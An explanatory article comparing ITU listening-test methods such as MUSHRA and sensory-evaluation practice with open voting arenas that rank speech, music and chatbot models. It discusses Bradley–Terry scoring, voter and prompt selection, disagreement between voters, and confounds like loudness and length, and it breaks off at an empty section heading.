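# Using Listening-Test Methods to Improve Preference Leaderboards for Generative Models

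## How listening tests and open arenas work

A preference leaderboard ranks generative models (programs that produce text, speech, music or images on request) by which outputs people choose when they compare them. Most of these leaderboards come from arenas, which are open websites where a visitor gets outputs from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into a score for each model. The best-known arena opened as Chatbot Arena on 24 April 2023, was later called LMArena and is now just Arena, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arena (AI platform)*. It started with chatbots, and other groups have since built arenas for synthetic speech, music, images, video and programming help.

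Audio engineers had been collecting this kind of judgment for decades in listening tests, where people judge sounds under a fixed protocol. Someone designing a codec (a program that compresses sound to save space or bandwidth) can measure many properties of the output, but needs listeners to judge whether it sounds good. Listening tests are still the most reliable way to measure the quality of an audio system, according to *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), a standard from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

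Both methods hide the systems' names from the people judging them, but otherwise have little in common. In a listening test, the experimenter chooses the participants, sounds, comparison samples and scale, and everyone follows the same rules. In an arena, visitors come on their own, often supply the question, and may vote once or hundreds of times. People selected or trained for a listening test are usually called assessors, while those who visit an arena are called voters.

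Suppose somebody runs an arena for six text-to-speech systems, A to F, which read sentences aloud in synthetic voices, and wants to know which sounds best. Six systems make 15 possible pairs, and in each vote, one listener compares one pair on one sentence. Speech is awkward to rank because the text leaves so much open. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025) points out that a speaker can stress any of the three words in "I like apples". The text doesn't indicate which one the system should stress. The arena's owner could also send the same six systems to a listening laboratory, where the people judging would face a very different task.

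### One MUSHRA trial

The laboratory would probably propose MUSHRA, short for "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor" and formally Recommendation ITU-R BS.1534. In *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation*, Sporer and Dick call it the most frequently used scheme for characterizing audio quality. The ITU designed it for systems of intermediate quality, which audibly degrade the sound, such as internet streaming at a low data rate and some kinds of digital radio.

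A listening test might compare eight codecs on one ten-second excerpt of castanets. The assessor's screen has one labelled button and eleven unlabelled ones, each of the eleven with its own slider. The labelled button plays the open reference, the original recording at full bandwidth. Eight of the unlabelled buttons play the codecs' versions, and another plays the original again as the hidden reference. The last two play the anchors, samples of known, lower quality. For the low anchor, the experimenter has filtered out everything above 3.5 kHz, which leaves the castanets about as muffled as an old telephone call. For the middle anchor, the cut-off is 7 kHz. The unlabelled buttons come in random order, and the test is double-blind, so neither the assessor nor the person running the session knows which is which.

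The assessor can switch between all twelve at will, almost instantly, and loop a stretch as short as half a second. This free switching is the main idea of the method. Two codecs may both sound far from the reference but close to each other, and ITU notes that an assessor who could compare each only with the reference might miss the difference between them.

The assessor scores every unlabelled signal, including the controls, from 0 to 100. The scale has five equal bands, labelled bad, poor, fair, good and excellent. The software should let the assessor move only the slider for the signal that is playing. The assessor gives 100 to the signal they believe is the original. ITU reports that people tend to form a rough impression first, then rank the signals, then score them.

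The ITU prefers that assessors rate a single attribute, "basic audio quality", which covers any difference they detect between a signal and the reference. An assessor who enjoys the duller sound of the 7 kHz anchor should still mark it down. The scale measures distance from the original, which is a sensible way to judge a codec.

Each trial covers one excerpt. The ITU asks for about one and a half times as many excerpts as systems, with a minimum of five, each lasting about ten seconds. A small group of experts should choose critical material, which is excerpts that reveal differences between the systems. Before the test, each assessor must complete training that covers the full range of flaws and all the test signals. When the test is tightly controlled, data from no more than 20 assessors are often enough.

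For the six invented speech systems, that would mean nine sentences, with nine unlabelled signals per trial (six systems, the hidden reference and two anchors). Each assessor gives 81 scores and twenty assessors give 1,620, a third of them for the reference and anchors. The reference and anchor scores provide fixed points for interpreting the rest. In an example from Sporer and Dick with eight listeners, the low anchor scored near 25, the middle anchor scored near 50, and recordings that had passed through the same codec different numbers of times ranged from 92 down to 40. The worst of these recordings therefore sounded somewhat worse than the middle anchor, which was filtered at 7 kHz. The hidden reference also helps check the assessors, because one who keeps marking it down probably can't hear which signal is the original.

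The test needs one adjustment for text-to-speech systems. Unlike a codec, which starts from a recording, a text-to-speech system starts from text, so there is no original to play as the reference. The laboratory could record a person reading the nine sentences, but systems A to F would read them with different voices and stresses, and the assessor would have to decide how much of the difference counts as damage.

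### Related tests

MUSHRA is unsuitable when all the systems are nearly perfect, because their scores crowd together at the top. The ITU warns that a test may be invalid if most scores fall between 80 and 100. For small impairments, engineers use an older standard, ITU-R BS.1116. The assessor compares an open reference with two unlabelled signals, one of which is the hidden reference and the other the system under test. The assessor decides which of the two is impaired, then grades the impairment from 5 (imperceptible) to 1 (very annoying). The method requires experienced listeners and patience, because each trial covers only one system.

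Telephone engineers used simpler methods, set out in ITU-T P.800. In the best-known one, a listener hears one speech sample at a time and rates it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), with no reference. The average of the ratings is the mean opinion score, or MOS. Speech synthesis researchers adopted the MOS, and it still appears in many papers on new systems. In a comparison version of the P.800 test, the listener hears two samples and says how much better or worse the second is. ITU recounts that the European Broadcasting Union tried the telephone methods on typical broadcast sound and found none that combined an absolute scale, comparison with a reference and small statistical uncertainty from a reasonable number of assessors. MUSHRA was meant to offer all three.

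A later recommendation, ITU-T P.808, moves the telephone tests out of the laboratory. Paid workers on a crowdsourcing site rate the samples at home, on their own equipment. Because the experimenter can no longer see the room, P.808 adds checks on the listener's hearing, headphones and surroundings, a short training round, and questions with known answers. It resembles an arena more closely than the other audio standards do, though the experimenter still recruits the workers and chooses every sample.

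Sensory evaluation is a wider field that developed mostly around food and drink, and it studies how people perceive products through their senses. Its practitioners give different questions to different groups of people. To learn whether anyone can taste a change of recipe, they run a discrimination test, for instance by asking people to find the odd one out of three cups. To describe the product, they have a small trained panel score attributes such as sweetness or crunch. To learn whether people like it, they ask untrained consumers, because a panel that has spent weeks learning to notice bitterness no longer represents ordinary buyers. A MUSHRA panel is closer to the trained tasters, and an arena is a very large consumer test.

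### One arena vote

According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), a visitor to Arena selects a chat, types a prompt and gets two answers. The platform chooses the two models. The visitor may continue the conversation with both before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analyses votes from May 2023 to August 2024, lists four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote cast once the names are visible does not affect the leaderboard, and one person may vote as often as they like. After each vote the platform draws two new models, even in the middle of a chat.

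The founders asked visitors only which of two answers was better, because they thought it would be hard to hold so many different people to one grading standard (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). They also left the prompt box empty to collect the kinds of questions people really ask. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models. The text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 ranks 427 models using 9,241,799 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 points (Arena, 2026). Each vote involves two models, so the average is about 43,000 votes per model. Across all its leaderboards, Arena (2026) has reported more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly users.

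Arenas for sound follow the same pattern, with adjustments that bring some of them a little closer to a listening test. In TTS Arena, which compares text-to-speech systems, voters sign in with an account at least 30 days old on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The voter types an English line of up to 1,000 characters or presses a button for a random one, and two anonymous systems read it. The voting buttons unlock once the voter has listened to enough of each clip. TTS Arena's *Voting* then has the voter choose the clip that sounds more human, with no option to tie or skip. A vote counts toward the public ratings only if the line comes unchanged from the site's own pool and has not been used before, so votes on lines that people write themselves don't affect the ranking.

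*Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where voters write their own prompts, such as a request for a folk song about a cat. A language model checks each request and passes it only to systems that can handle it, since some cannot produce vocals. The site waits for both tracks before delivering either, so that faster systems gain no advantage, and it hides the length of each track. Voters must play at least four seconds of each track, then choose from the same four options as in Chatbot Arena. Those who pick a winner can download that track as a small reward. Music Arena began on a much smaller scale than Arena. Paper Notes' *Music Arena* reports 1,420 battles, 373 users and 1,051 valid votes in its first five weeks, from 28 July to 31 August 2025.

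Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs the Speech Arena and writes its prompts around uses such as customer service, entertainment and voice assistants. Voters play at least three seconds of each of two samples and choose the one that sounds more natural. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena* recommends a quiet room and good headphones, which is as close as an arena comes to specifying listening conditions. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* covers 84 models. In a 2026 snapshot, Artificial Analysis ranked Simba 3.2 first with 1,229 points and Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus second with 1,227. Each score had an uncertainty of ±16 points and was based on about 1,600 samples.

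### From votes to scores

A MUSHRA score is an average or a median of numbers that people gave. An arena has no such numbers, only a long list of wins and losses, and most arenas convert it with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. The model gives each system a single strength. The chance that one system beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. On the scale that most arenas show, which imitates the Elo ratings of chess players, the formula is

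P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(RA − RB)/400))

where RA and RB are the two scores. Suppose that in the invented speech arena system A has 1,100 points and system B has 1,000. The difference is 100, and −100/400 is −0.25. Ten to the power −0.25 is about 0.562, and 1/1.562 is about 0.64. System A should therefore win about 64% of the decisive votes between them, a decisive vote being one that picks a winner. With equal scores the formula gives 50%, a gap of 200 points gives 76% and a gap of 400 gives 91%.

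On Arena's text board of 22 November 2026, the first-place model led the second by seven points, which corresponds to winning 51% of decisive votes between them. Its 34-point lead over the fifteenth-place model corresponds to winning 55%.

The formula can also convert votes into a score gap. If A wins 640 of 1,000 decisive votes against B, the gap between them is 400 × log10(640/360), or about 100 points. With six systems and 15 pairs, the gaps will not fit together perfectly, so a program looks for the six scores that make all the recorded votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Votes on some pairs also help predict the results of others. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, then under the model A should beat C 76% of the time, even if no voter has ever compared A with C. Large arenas depend on such predictions because 427 models make 90,951 possible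 pairs.

Chiang and colleagues write the same model with natural exponentials, P = 1/(1 + e^(ξB − ξA)), where ξ is the strength. Multiplying ξ by 400/ln 10, about 174, and adding a constant converts it to the chess-like scale. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call this step purely cosmetic. They multiply by 400, which gives the earlier formula when the strengths are in powers of ten, and add 1,000. The constant is arbitrary because the formula uses only differences, and TTS Arena's *Ranking* centres its scores on 1,500. A score of 1,200 is therefore no measure on its own of how good a system sounds, whereas a 60 on a MUSHRA scale can at least be compared with a reference and two anchors.

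Votes without a winner need separate treatment. *RSI Arena* (2026) was a small arena that ran for four days at a conference and online. Of the 1,291 votes counted, 1,003 were decisive, 159 were ties and 129 were votes that both answers were bad. The basic formula covers only decisive votes, although an analyst can enter a tie as half a win for each side.

The scores come with confidence intervals, and operators differ in how they use them to rank models. Arena sorts by score and shows a range of possible ranks beside it. TTS Arena sorts by the lower end of the interval, which keeps a new model from ranking high on a few lucky wins. It also leaves a model off the leaderboard until it has 100 votes.

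New systems can join an open arena at any time. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists eight additions to the search leaderboard on 13 October 2026, and companies also enter unreleased models under codenames. A MUSHRA test has a fixed list of systems, and the ITU recommends at most 12 signals in a trial. To add a seventh speech system to the six in the invented example, an experimenter has to bring the assessors back.

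| | MUSHRA test | MOS test | Arena (text) | Speech and music arenas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Experienced assessors after training, often 20 or fewer | A laboratory panel, or paid online workers under P.808 | Any visitor | Any visitor; TTS Arena requires an account at least 30 days old |
| What they judge | Short excerpts that experts pick to reveal differences | Speech samples that the experimenter picks | Answers to the visitor's own prompt | Clips from the visitor's prompt (Music Arena) or the operator's text (Speech Arena, rated votes on TTS Arena) |
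| Comparison points | Open and hidden reference, two anchors, all the other systems | None in the basic version | One other answer | One other clip |
| Response options | 0 to 100 for every unlabelled signal | 1 to 5 for each sample | A, B, tie, both bad | A or B on TTS Arena; also tie and both bad on Music Arena |
| Entry of systems | Closed list before the test | Closed list before the test | Continual, including unreleased models | Continual |

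## Deciding what to ask and whom to ask

The owner of the hypothetical speech arena wants to know which of six systems sounds best. Before recruiting anyone, a sensory scientist would ask whether the owner cares about differences between the systems or about how much people like them. Lawless (2013), in *Quantitative Sensory Analysis*, calls matching the test to its purpose the central dogma of sensory evaluation.

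### Trained panels and consumers

People who detect and describe differences are there to measure the product, so it doesn't matter whether they would buy it. *Sensory analysis* (2023), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on choosing and training assessors, describes a panel as a "measuring instrument" whose results depend on its members. It distinguishes naive assessors, who meet no particular criterion, from screened assessors, who have passed tests of their senses. Trained assessors have also learned one or more methods, and expert assessors have proven sensitivity and enough experience to give repeatable judgments.

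For a consumer test, Lawless wants participants who regularly use the kind of product being tested, chosen more or less at random from all such users, regardless of how sharp their senses are.

A trained panel is a poor source of preferences because training teaches assessors to leave their own preferences out and apply set criteria, and because a panel of about ten people could never represent a market (Ares and Varela, *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*). ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2014), the standard for consumer tests, excludes trained people. To limit the effects of practice even among ordinary consumers, it recommends at least three months between one person's tests of the same product. It also advises against recruiting a manufacturer's own staff, who may recognise the product and favour it.

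The case against asking consumers to describe a product is weaker. Lawless points out that they have no common vocabulary. A panel leader usually has to teach the word "astringency" with samples, so a consumer's rating of it would mean little. But Ares and Varela cite an experiment with vanilla milk desserts in which most individual consumers could not use a scale to show differences in texture, yet their average ratings showed the same differences between desserts that a trained panel had found. They also cite evidence that trained assessors do no better than consumers on kinds of samples they haven't trained on. That should concern anyone who plans to use a codec panel for generative models, because listeners trained to hear compression damage may be no better than others at noticing that a synthetic voice has stressed the wrong word.

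### Two tasks in one vote

A voter asked "Which is better?" has to notice a difference and then decide whether they care about it, but the arena records only the vote.

Suppose that in the invented arena, systems D and E differ only in a faint buzz on E. Thirty percent of voters hear the buzz, and all of them choose D. The other 70% guess, and half of them pick D, so D wins 65% of the votes. Systems A and C have voices that every voter can tell apart, and 65% prefer A's. The Bradley–Terry formula converts both results to a gap of about 108 points. E's developer should remove the buzz, but C's developer may have nothing to fix, since 35% of voters prefer C's voice. If every voter wore good headphones, D's share could rise towards 100%, while A's would probably stay at 65%.

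A tie button doesn't separate the two cases either, because voters can press it when the clips sound identical or when they sound different but equally pleasant.

Noticing flaws in text often depends more on knowledge than on keen senses. A voter who doesn't know the right dose of a medicine can't mark an answer down for getting it wrong, so they will vote based on whatever else they notice.

### Wording the question

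A MUSHRA assessor rates "basic audio quality" by comparing each signal with the reference. The ITU later published *Method for the subjective quality assessment of audible differences of sound systems* (2019), or BS.2132, for cases where no suitable reference exists. Its assessors rate "overall subjective quality". The ITU explains that both terms cover the same perceived properties, but a BS.2132 assessor compares each signal only with an internal reference, which is how they expect it to sound. The trial is otherwise much like a MUSHRA trial. The ITU recommends between five and nine systems, so systems A to F would fit.

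BS.2132 suits synthetic speech better than MUSHRA because text has no single correct reading. Its weakness is that assessors have different expectations. One may imagine an audiobook narrator and another a satnav. The arena's owner could reduce the problem by asking about a specific use on the ballot, such as "Which voice would you rather have read you a novel?", though the answers would then apply only to novels.

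The MUSHRA standard permits questions about attributes other than overall quality, but only one per trial, because several questions about the same sound can overload or confuse listeners. In BS.2132, assessors first rate overall quality and then, if the experimenter wants, rate separate attributes such as how accurately they can locate a sound. The experimenter can then estimate how much each attribute contributes to the overall rating. The ITU prefers attributes from established word lists with clear definitions. The overall rating should come first because thinking about one flaw can influence it. Researchers comparing speech systems in Indian languages locked each listener's overall vote before asking about six attributes.

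Voters choose the "better" clip on Music Arena, the "more human" one on TTS Arena and the "more natural" one on the Speech Arena, and these wordings can lead to different answers. A voice that hesitates and swallows the ends of its words may sound very human, but a publisher wouldn't want it for an audiobook. The question about humanness may also stop distinguishing between systems as they improve. King judges that synthetic speech is now natural enough to deceive listeners. When both clips would pass for a person, a voter who must choose has to guess or pick the voice they like more.

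A narrower question can cause trouble if voters don't share an understanding of its key word, as with astringency. In *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026), visitors to an arena saw two texts and picked the "sloppier" one or marked both, slop being the stiff, repetitive prose that people associate with AI. Of 1,587 accepted votes, 1,209 picked one text and 378 marked both. The ranking was too noisy to confirm or contradict the paper's automatic slop score, partly because each of the 18 models had fewer than 200 recorded games. Disagreement about what slop is probably contributed too. The paper cites an earlier study by Shaib and colleagues in which pairs of annotators labelled texts as slop or not, with agreement between −0.15 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

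An operator can also leave the question broad and look for the reasons behind votes afterwards. *DSArena* (2026), which describes an arena for AI agents that analyse data, adds features of each report to the Bradley–Terry model to see which ones go with winning, and corrects for voters' tendency to favour one side of the screen. This requires no extra effort from voters, but it shows only associations. If long reports win, voters may like length, or better analyses may need more space.

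### The case for realism

Kim and colleagues, who built Music Arena, accept that listening studies are the gold standard for judging music generators, but argue that current ones lack rigour. They consider the results inconsistent because win rates and mean opinion scores depend on the interface, the systems compared and the listeners, all of which researchers choose anew for each study. The studies also cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each on crowdsourcing sites, and participants listen in contrived situations to music they never asked for. In an arena, visitors get free music in exchange for votes, and the same crowd judges every system using the same procedure.

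The complaint about inconsistency is fair for ad hoc studies but much less so for standardized ones. Standards bodies specify the interface, how listeners are chosen and what the test report must contain, so that another laboratory can repeat the work. Arenas are also inconsistent, because their visitors change over time and differ from one arena to another.

Arenas are much cheaper, especially in a field where a new system may appear every week, but the comparison should also account for the quality of each judgment. The ITU prefers experienced assessors because they reach a reliable result faster than beginners. The experimenter measures this experience by having assessors rate some samples twice and checking that they separate different samples and give similar scores to the same one. The ITU adds that most inexperienced assessors become more sensitive to flaws after frequent exposure.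 An arena where people may vote hundreds of times will therefore collect many of its votes from untrained regulars who are more sensitive to flaws than newcomers. ISO's three-month gap between tests is meant to prevent this change in sensitivity.

Whether realistic listening conditions are useful depends on the task. They get in the way when the task is to find a faint buzz, which a MUSHRA assessor may do by looping half a second of sound, something nobody does for pleasure. When the question is what people like, Kim and colleagues have a strong point, because the person who wanted a folk song about a cat knows better than any panel whether this is the song they wanted. Even so, comparing two songs side by side and voting after as little as four seconds differs considerably from ordinary listening.

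Experimenters can also test ordinary users under controlled conditions, instead of relying on trained listeners or an uncontrolled website. In ISO's consumer tests, ordinary users judge anonymous products under controlled presentation, without talking to each other. When a laboratory lacks the figures to calculate a sample size, ISO requires at least 100 people, and it never accepts fewer than 60.

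Unlike arena voters, those consumers have a known relationship to a population. ISO calls representativeness the foremost quality of a sample, and has the client and the laboratory agree on a target population before recruiting by how often people use the product, along with age, sex, occupation and so on. Kim and colleagues expect their own voters to be disproportionately American and enthusiastic about AI. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), which uses well over 100,000 English-language votes from Arena, notes that such data reflect users' decisions to visit Arena and then to vote. The nine million votes on Arena's text leaderboard make the scores very precise, but they can't make the voters representative of people who never visit.

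### How much voters disagree

A representative average would still hide differences of taste, which may be large. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tried to measure them with public Chatbot Arena votes. Of 13,383 users, they kept the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. They ranked 20 models separately for each person and compared each ranking with the overall one using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. With Bradley–Terry scores, the average correlation was 0.04, and 66 people were below 0.1. With Elo ratings, which start equal and move a little after every vote, the average was 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

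Each person cast too few votes to support that. These 115 people had an average of 59 queries each, and some had only 25. At one vote per query, 59 votes among 20 models give each model about six appearances, and 25 votes give it two or three. If everyone had the same taste and a model won 65% of its votes overall, it would still win three or fewer of its six votes with 35% of people by chance. Rankings built from so few votes would therefore differ from the overall ranking even without any difference in taste.

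The gap between 0.04 and 0.43 is also a warning, because both figures come from the same people and votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suspect that Elo smooths individuals towards the aggregate, hiding some of their disagreement. But each person's Elo ratings start equal and change only with that person's votes, so nothing pulls them towards the overall order. A likelier explanation is that the Bradley–Terry fit is unreliable with so few votes. Without some correction, a model that won its only two votes gets an infinite strength estimate and ranks above one that won nine out of ten. If that is the cause, 0.43 is the better guide, and it suggests a fair amount of shared taste underneath the noise.

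A simple check, which Gârbacea and colleagues do not report, would be to split each person's votes into two random halves, make a ranking from each half, and see how well the two rankings agree. If a person's two rankings match each other no better than they match the overall ranking, the data provide no evidence of personal taste.

The researchers tested whether the topics people ask about and the way they write predict their rankings. On 18 people left out of the training data, the error was 35% lower for Elo ratings and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry scores than when predicting the average ranking for everyone. Some of this gain is probably real, but the researchers picked the best network designs by their error on those same 18 people, which makes the gain look larger than it should.

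In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) show what can happen if voters fall into camps, with an example that carries over to the six invented speech systems. Suppose 60% of voters rank the systems A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. A comes first on the leaderboard and F last. Voters in the 40% who try the top three will be disappointed, because their favourites are F, E and D. Haghtalab and colleagues then construct a second population with the same result for every pair of systems, but in which everyone's favourite is A, B or C. The leaderboard is identical for both populations but works well only for the second.

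The operator can't tell these populations apart from pooled votes, however many there are, without knowing which votes came from the same person. Music Arena's design allows this without storing identities, by turning each visitor's IP address into a scrambled code that stays the same across votes.

### One ranking or several

Most arenas publish one main ranking for everyone. This is reasonable if readers resemble the voters or if people's tastes are similar. The operator can help readers judge whether the ranking applies to them by saying who the voters are.

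Haghtalab and colleagues propose keeping a single ranking but changing how operators compute it. They require that for any top group of *k* models, no more than about 1/*k* of users prefer any one excluded model to every model in the group. In the example, 40% of voters, more than a third, prefer F to all of A, B and C, so F has to move into the top three. They tested the idea on simulated users, treating the 20 largest prompt categories in a release of Arena data as 20 camps with their own tastes. When tastes within each camp were close, the ordinary ranking broke the rule for the top four and top five models, while the new methods never did. When tastes within the camps varied widely, the ordinary ranking didn't break it either. The simulation assumed that these camps exist, so it can't show that real users form them.

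The method also has practical drawbacks. The operator must choose each voter's pairs based on that person's earlier votes, so the method is of little use with visitors who vote only once. Readers would also misunderstand the result. F would rank in the top three despite losing 60 to 40 against every other system, and most people would take that to mean it is one of the three best.

Separate rankings by group are easier to read but need more people. ISO calls for at least 60 consumers in each group that the experimenter plans to analyse separately, though fewer may be enough if one balanced analysis covers all the groups. It treats groups identified only from the results as a source of new hypotheses. Each person also gives many more judgements in a consumer test than in an arena. If 60 people over 65 visited the speech arena and voted twice each, they would supply 120 votes for 15 pairs,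 or eight per pair. The arena's owner would also have to ask visitors their age, and some would leave or give a false answer.

Grouping by task avoids the personal questions, because the prompt already reveals the task. Haghtalab and colleagues cite Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method that estimates a separate ranking for each prompt. It would help a programmer choose a model for code, but it would give two programmers the same ranking for the same request even if they wanted different things.

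A leaderboard could also publish an expert ranking beside the users' ranking. ISO's 2023 standard defines two kinds of expert. An expert in the general sense has the knowledge to give an opinion in some field, like a doctor who checks medical answers. An expert sensory assessor has proven sensitivity and makes repeatable judgments. Chatbot arenas mostly need experts in the general sense, while speech arenas mostly need sensory assessors, although someone who speaks the language well should check pronunciation.

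Separate expert and user rankings look like the best choice for the invented speech arena. About 20 experienced listeners could rate buzzes, mispronunciations and misplaced stresses, one attribute at a time, while the open vote continued to show which voice people prefer. Lawless describes companies using a sensitive panel as a safety net, because if its members can't tell two products apart under controlled conditions, consumers probably can't either, though any test can be wrong. If the panel does hear a difference, only the users can show whether it matters. The owner should not average the two rankings, because a system with a slight buzz and a lovely voice might come last with the panel and first with the voters, and its developer needs to know both.

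## Choosing prompts and preparing the samples

Suppose that in the invented speech arena, systems A and F sound equally good on ordinary sentences, but A misreads half of the sentences that contain a number or an abbreviation, while F reads them all correctly. Voters always reject a misread sentence and otherwise split evenly. If 5% of the sentences contain a number or an abbreviation, F wins about 51% of the votes and leads A by 9 points. If all of them do, F wins 75% and leads by 191 points. The systems and voters are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the sentences strongly influences the ranking.

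### Critical material

Audio engineers look for test items that expose faults. Under the MUSHRA standard, material is critical if it stresses the systems under test. The ITU warns that no single set of recordings does this for all systems, so the experimenter has to search for items that stress each system in the particular test. A small group of expert listeners tries a broad range of recordings on all the systems, keeps those that expose faults and documents the choice. This usually takes a long time, but the ITU insists on it because an experiment without critical material for each system will miss real differences.

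The standard also limits the experts to material a broadcaster might plausibly transmit, so they may not use artificial signals built to break a particular codec. They should consider how often each kind of material occurs in real broadcasts, and avoid excerpts so attractive or so tiresome that assessors stop listening for faults. Every system then processes the same excerpts.

If assessors find no difference between systems, the ITU accepts that result only when the experimenter has shown, with data, that the test was sensitive enough to find one. Six speech systems that read "Good morning, everyone" might all score 90 out of 100, and the owner would still not know how well they read a prescription. Arenas rarely meet the ITU's condition. Two models with nearly equal scores may be equally good, or visitors may have given them only requests that are easy for both.

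Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes the closest thing to critical material for synthetic speech, a set of sentences that each contain at least one difficult span. The pronunciation of some spans depends on context, such as "wound" in a sentence about bandages. Others contain shorthand like 6'2", or an email address that the system must read out exactly. All systems read the same sentences, and reviewers who don't know the systems' names judge whether each span sounds natural and correct. A system's score is the number of yes answers divided by the total number of yes and no answers. Reviewers don't vote for a favourite, so a system with a dull voice can still score well.

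Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark* uses a different set, made up of 500 private prompts adapted from recorded conversations, interviews and simulated calls to a bank. The prompts keep the hesitations and false starts, and include both predictable and unpredictable wording. All numbers are spelled out, so no system has to work out how to read "4:15 PM". A system that stumbles over times and prices would therefore lose points for it on the first set but not on this one. That is reasonable, since Design Arena asks only which voice sounds more human, but it shows how much the choice of prompts can affect scores. *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, which describes tests of eight groups of speech abilities, reports that no text-to-speech configuration came in the top five in all eight.

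Generative models make the search for critical material harder in two ways. Experts can look for weaknesses only in systems they have heard, and a system added later may have no trouble with the sentences that separated the earlier ones. A generative model may also read the same line differently each time. Artificial Analysis generates each sample once and uses it for all votes on that line, which lets its staff check the clips beforehand. But one unlucky reading then counts against a system in every vote on that line. Using two or three readings per line would reduce the effect of an unlucky one, as long as the operator doesn't pick out the best.

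### Prompts from visitors

When users choose their own prompts, many of the prompts are easy. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from comparisons inside its chat application. An automatic classifier rated most prompts 3 or lower on a five-point difficulty scale, meaning that someone with a high-school or undergraduate education could usually answer them. Scale AI also compared versions of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, with and without extended thinking, in which the model works on a problem before answering. The thinking versions won more often on difficult prompts, but such prompts were too rare to affect the ranking.

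An audio engineer would call the difficult prompts the critical material and object that Scale AI included so much small talk that it obscured the differences between models. The ranking is still right for a person who mostly makes small talk, because extra thinking by the model does little for them. This is consistent with the ITU's instruction to consider how often material occurs. A leaderboard could usefully publish results for critical material, to show how systems differ, and for ordinary prompts, to show how often a user would encounter the difference.

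Arena selects difficult prompts from those its visitors have already typed. Its Expert leaderboard, launched in November 2025, uses the 5.5% of prompts that require the most specific and careful reasoning, and Arena reports that these prompts separate models more sharply. In February 2026, Arena began filtering noisy and underspecified prompts out of its text-to-image ranking. Choosing from real requests keeps some realism, but the Expert leaderboard has to discard more than 90% of the prompts.

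TTS Arena gives visitors little choice of prompt because it counts only votes on unused lines from its own pool. The operator can check the pool for unreadable text, and voters who know one system's quirks can't type a line that would reveal which system is speaking. Using only new lines also prevents regular voters from learning how each system reads a particular line.

Under this compromise, someone who wants to hear a Welsh place name or a passage from their own novel can listen to it, but their opinion of it doesn't count, although they may be the best judge. The pool may also contain few lines like the ones people type. If each line counts only once, it is used to compare only one pair of systems, so one system may get easier lines than another by chance. These differences mostly even out over thousands of votes, but the arena needs more votes to reach the same precision.

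The owner of the invented arena could avoid that last problem by choosing 100 lines and playing each one in all 15 pairings, to different voters. This would take 1,500 votes, and each system would appear in 500 of them, five times for each line. No voter should get the same line twice, so that nobody can learn to recognise a system by it. Lines that earlier visitors typed, with private details removed, would be a good source.

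### Loudness and length

Two clips of the same sentence can still differ in ways that sway voters but are irrelevant to the question. Loudness is the simplest case. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) made copies of synthetic speech clips that were 6 decibels louder, which doubles the amplitude and changes nothing else. Fifteen listeners then chose the clip with better overall naturalness and speech quality, or called a tie. Across 88 judgments of 12 pairs, the louder clip got 61% of the vote (95% interval 55% to 67%), counting each tie as half a vote.

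On the usual arena scale, 61% corresponds to about 79 points. The top two models on the Speech Arena were two points apart in the snapshot described earlier, so a difference in volume could easily change the order at the top of such a leaderboard. However, the experiment was small. The original clips were also rather quiet, so some listeners may have preferred the louder versions because they could hear them better. Raising the volume of speech that is already loud might have less effect.

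Huo and colleagues also gave 80 such pairs to five AI judges, models that compare two clips and pick one. The judges picked the louder clip 58% of the time on average, with individual judges ranging from 54% to 62%. An operator who replaced voters with these judges would still have to match the clips' volume.

Before a MUSHRA test, a group of skilled assessors sets the level of each excerpt by ear. Listeners may adjust the overall volume slightly during the test, but not between versions of the same excerpt. Artificial Analysis automatically converts all clips to one format and a common loudness. Every sound arena should do at least that, since it takes very little effort.

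Length is harder to deal with. Kim and colleagues had Music Arena hide each track's length so that people can't choose the longer one at a glance, but anyone who plays both to the end will learn which is longer. Cutting all tracks to the same length would keep listeners from judging how well a song ends. With speech, two clips of the same sentence differ in length mainly because the systems speak at different speeds. Pace is part of reading well, so the arena's operator should trim only the silence before and after the speech.

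People may not care much about length in speech. Huo and colleagues had listeners compare a concise sentence with a longer one that meant the same. The longer one got 55% of the listeners' votes, with an uncertainty interval that included 50%, and 71% of the AI judges' votes. The AI judges did not favour the concise clip when the researchers lengthened it with silence or played it twice, so fuller wording probably influenced their choices more than duration did.

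Chatbot users respond to length much more strongly. In Scale AI's data, an answer won only 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than its rival, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. An operator could tell all models to answer in 150 words, but that would change the task, because models would no longer get credit for being brief or detailed where appropriate.

### Voices, speed and formatting

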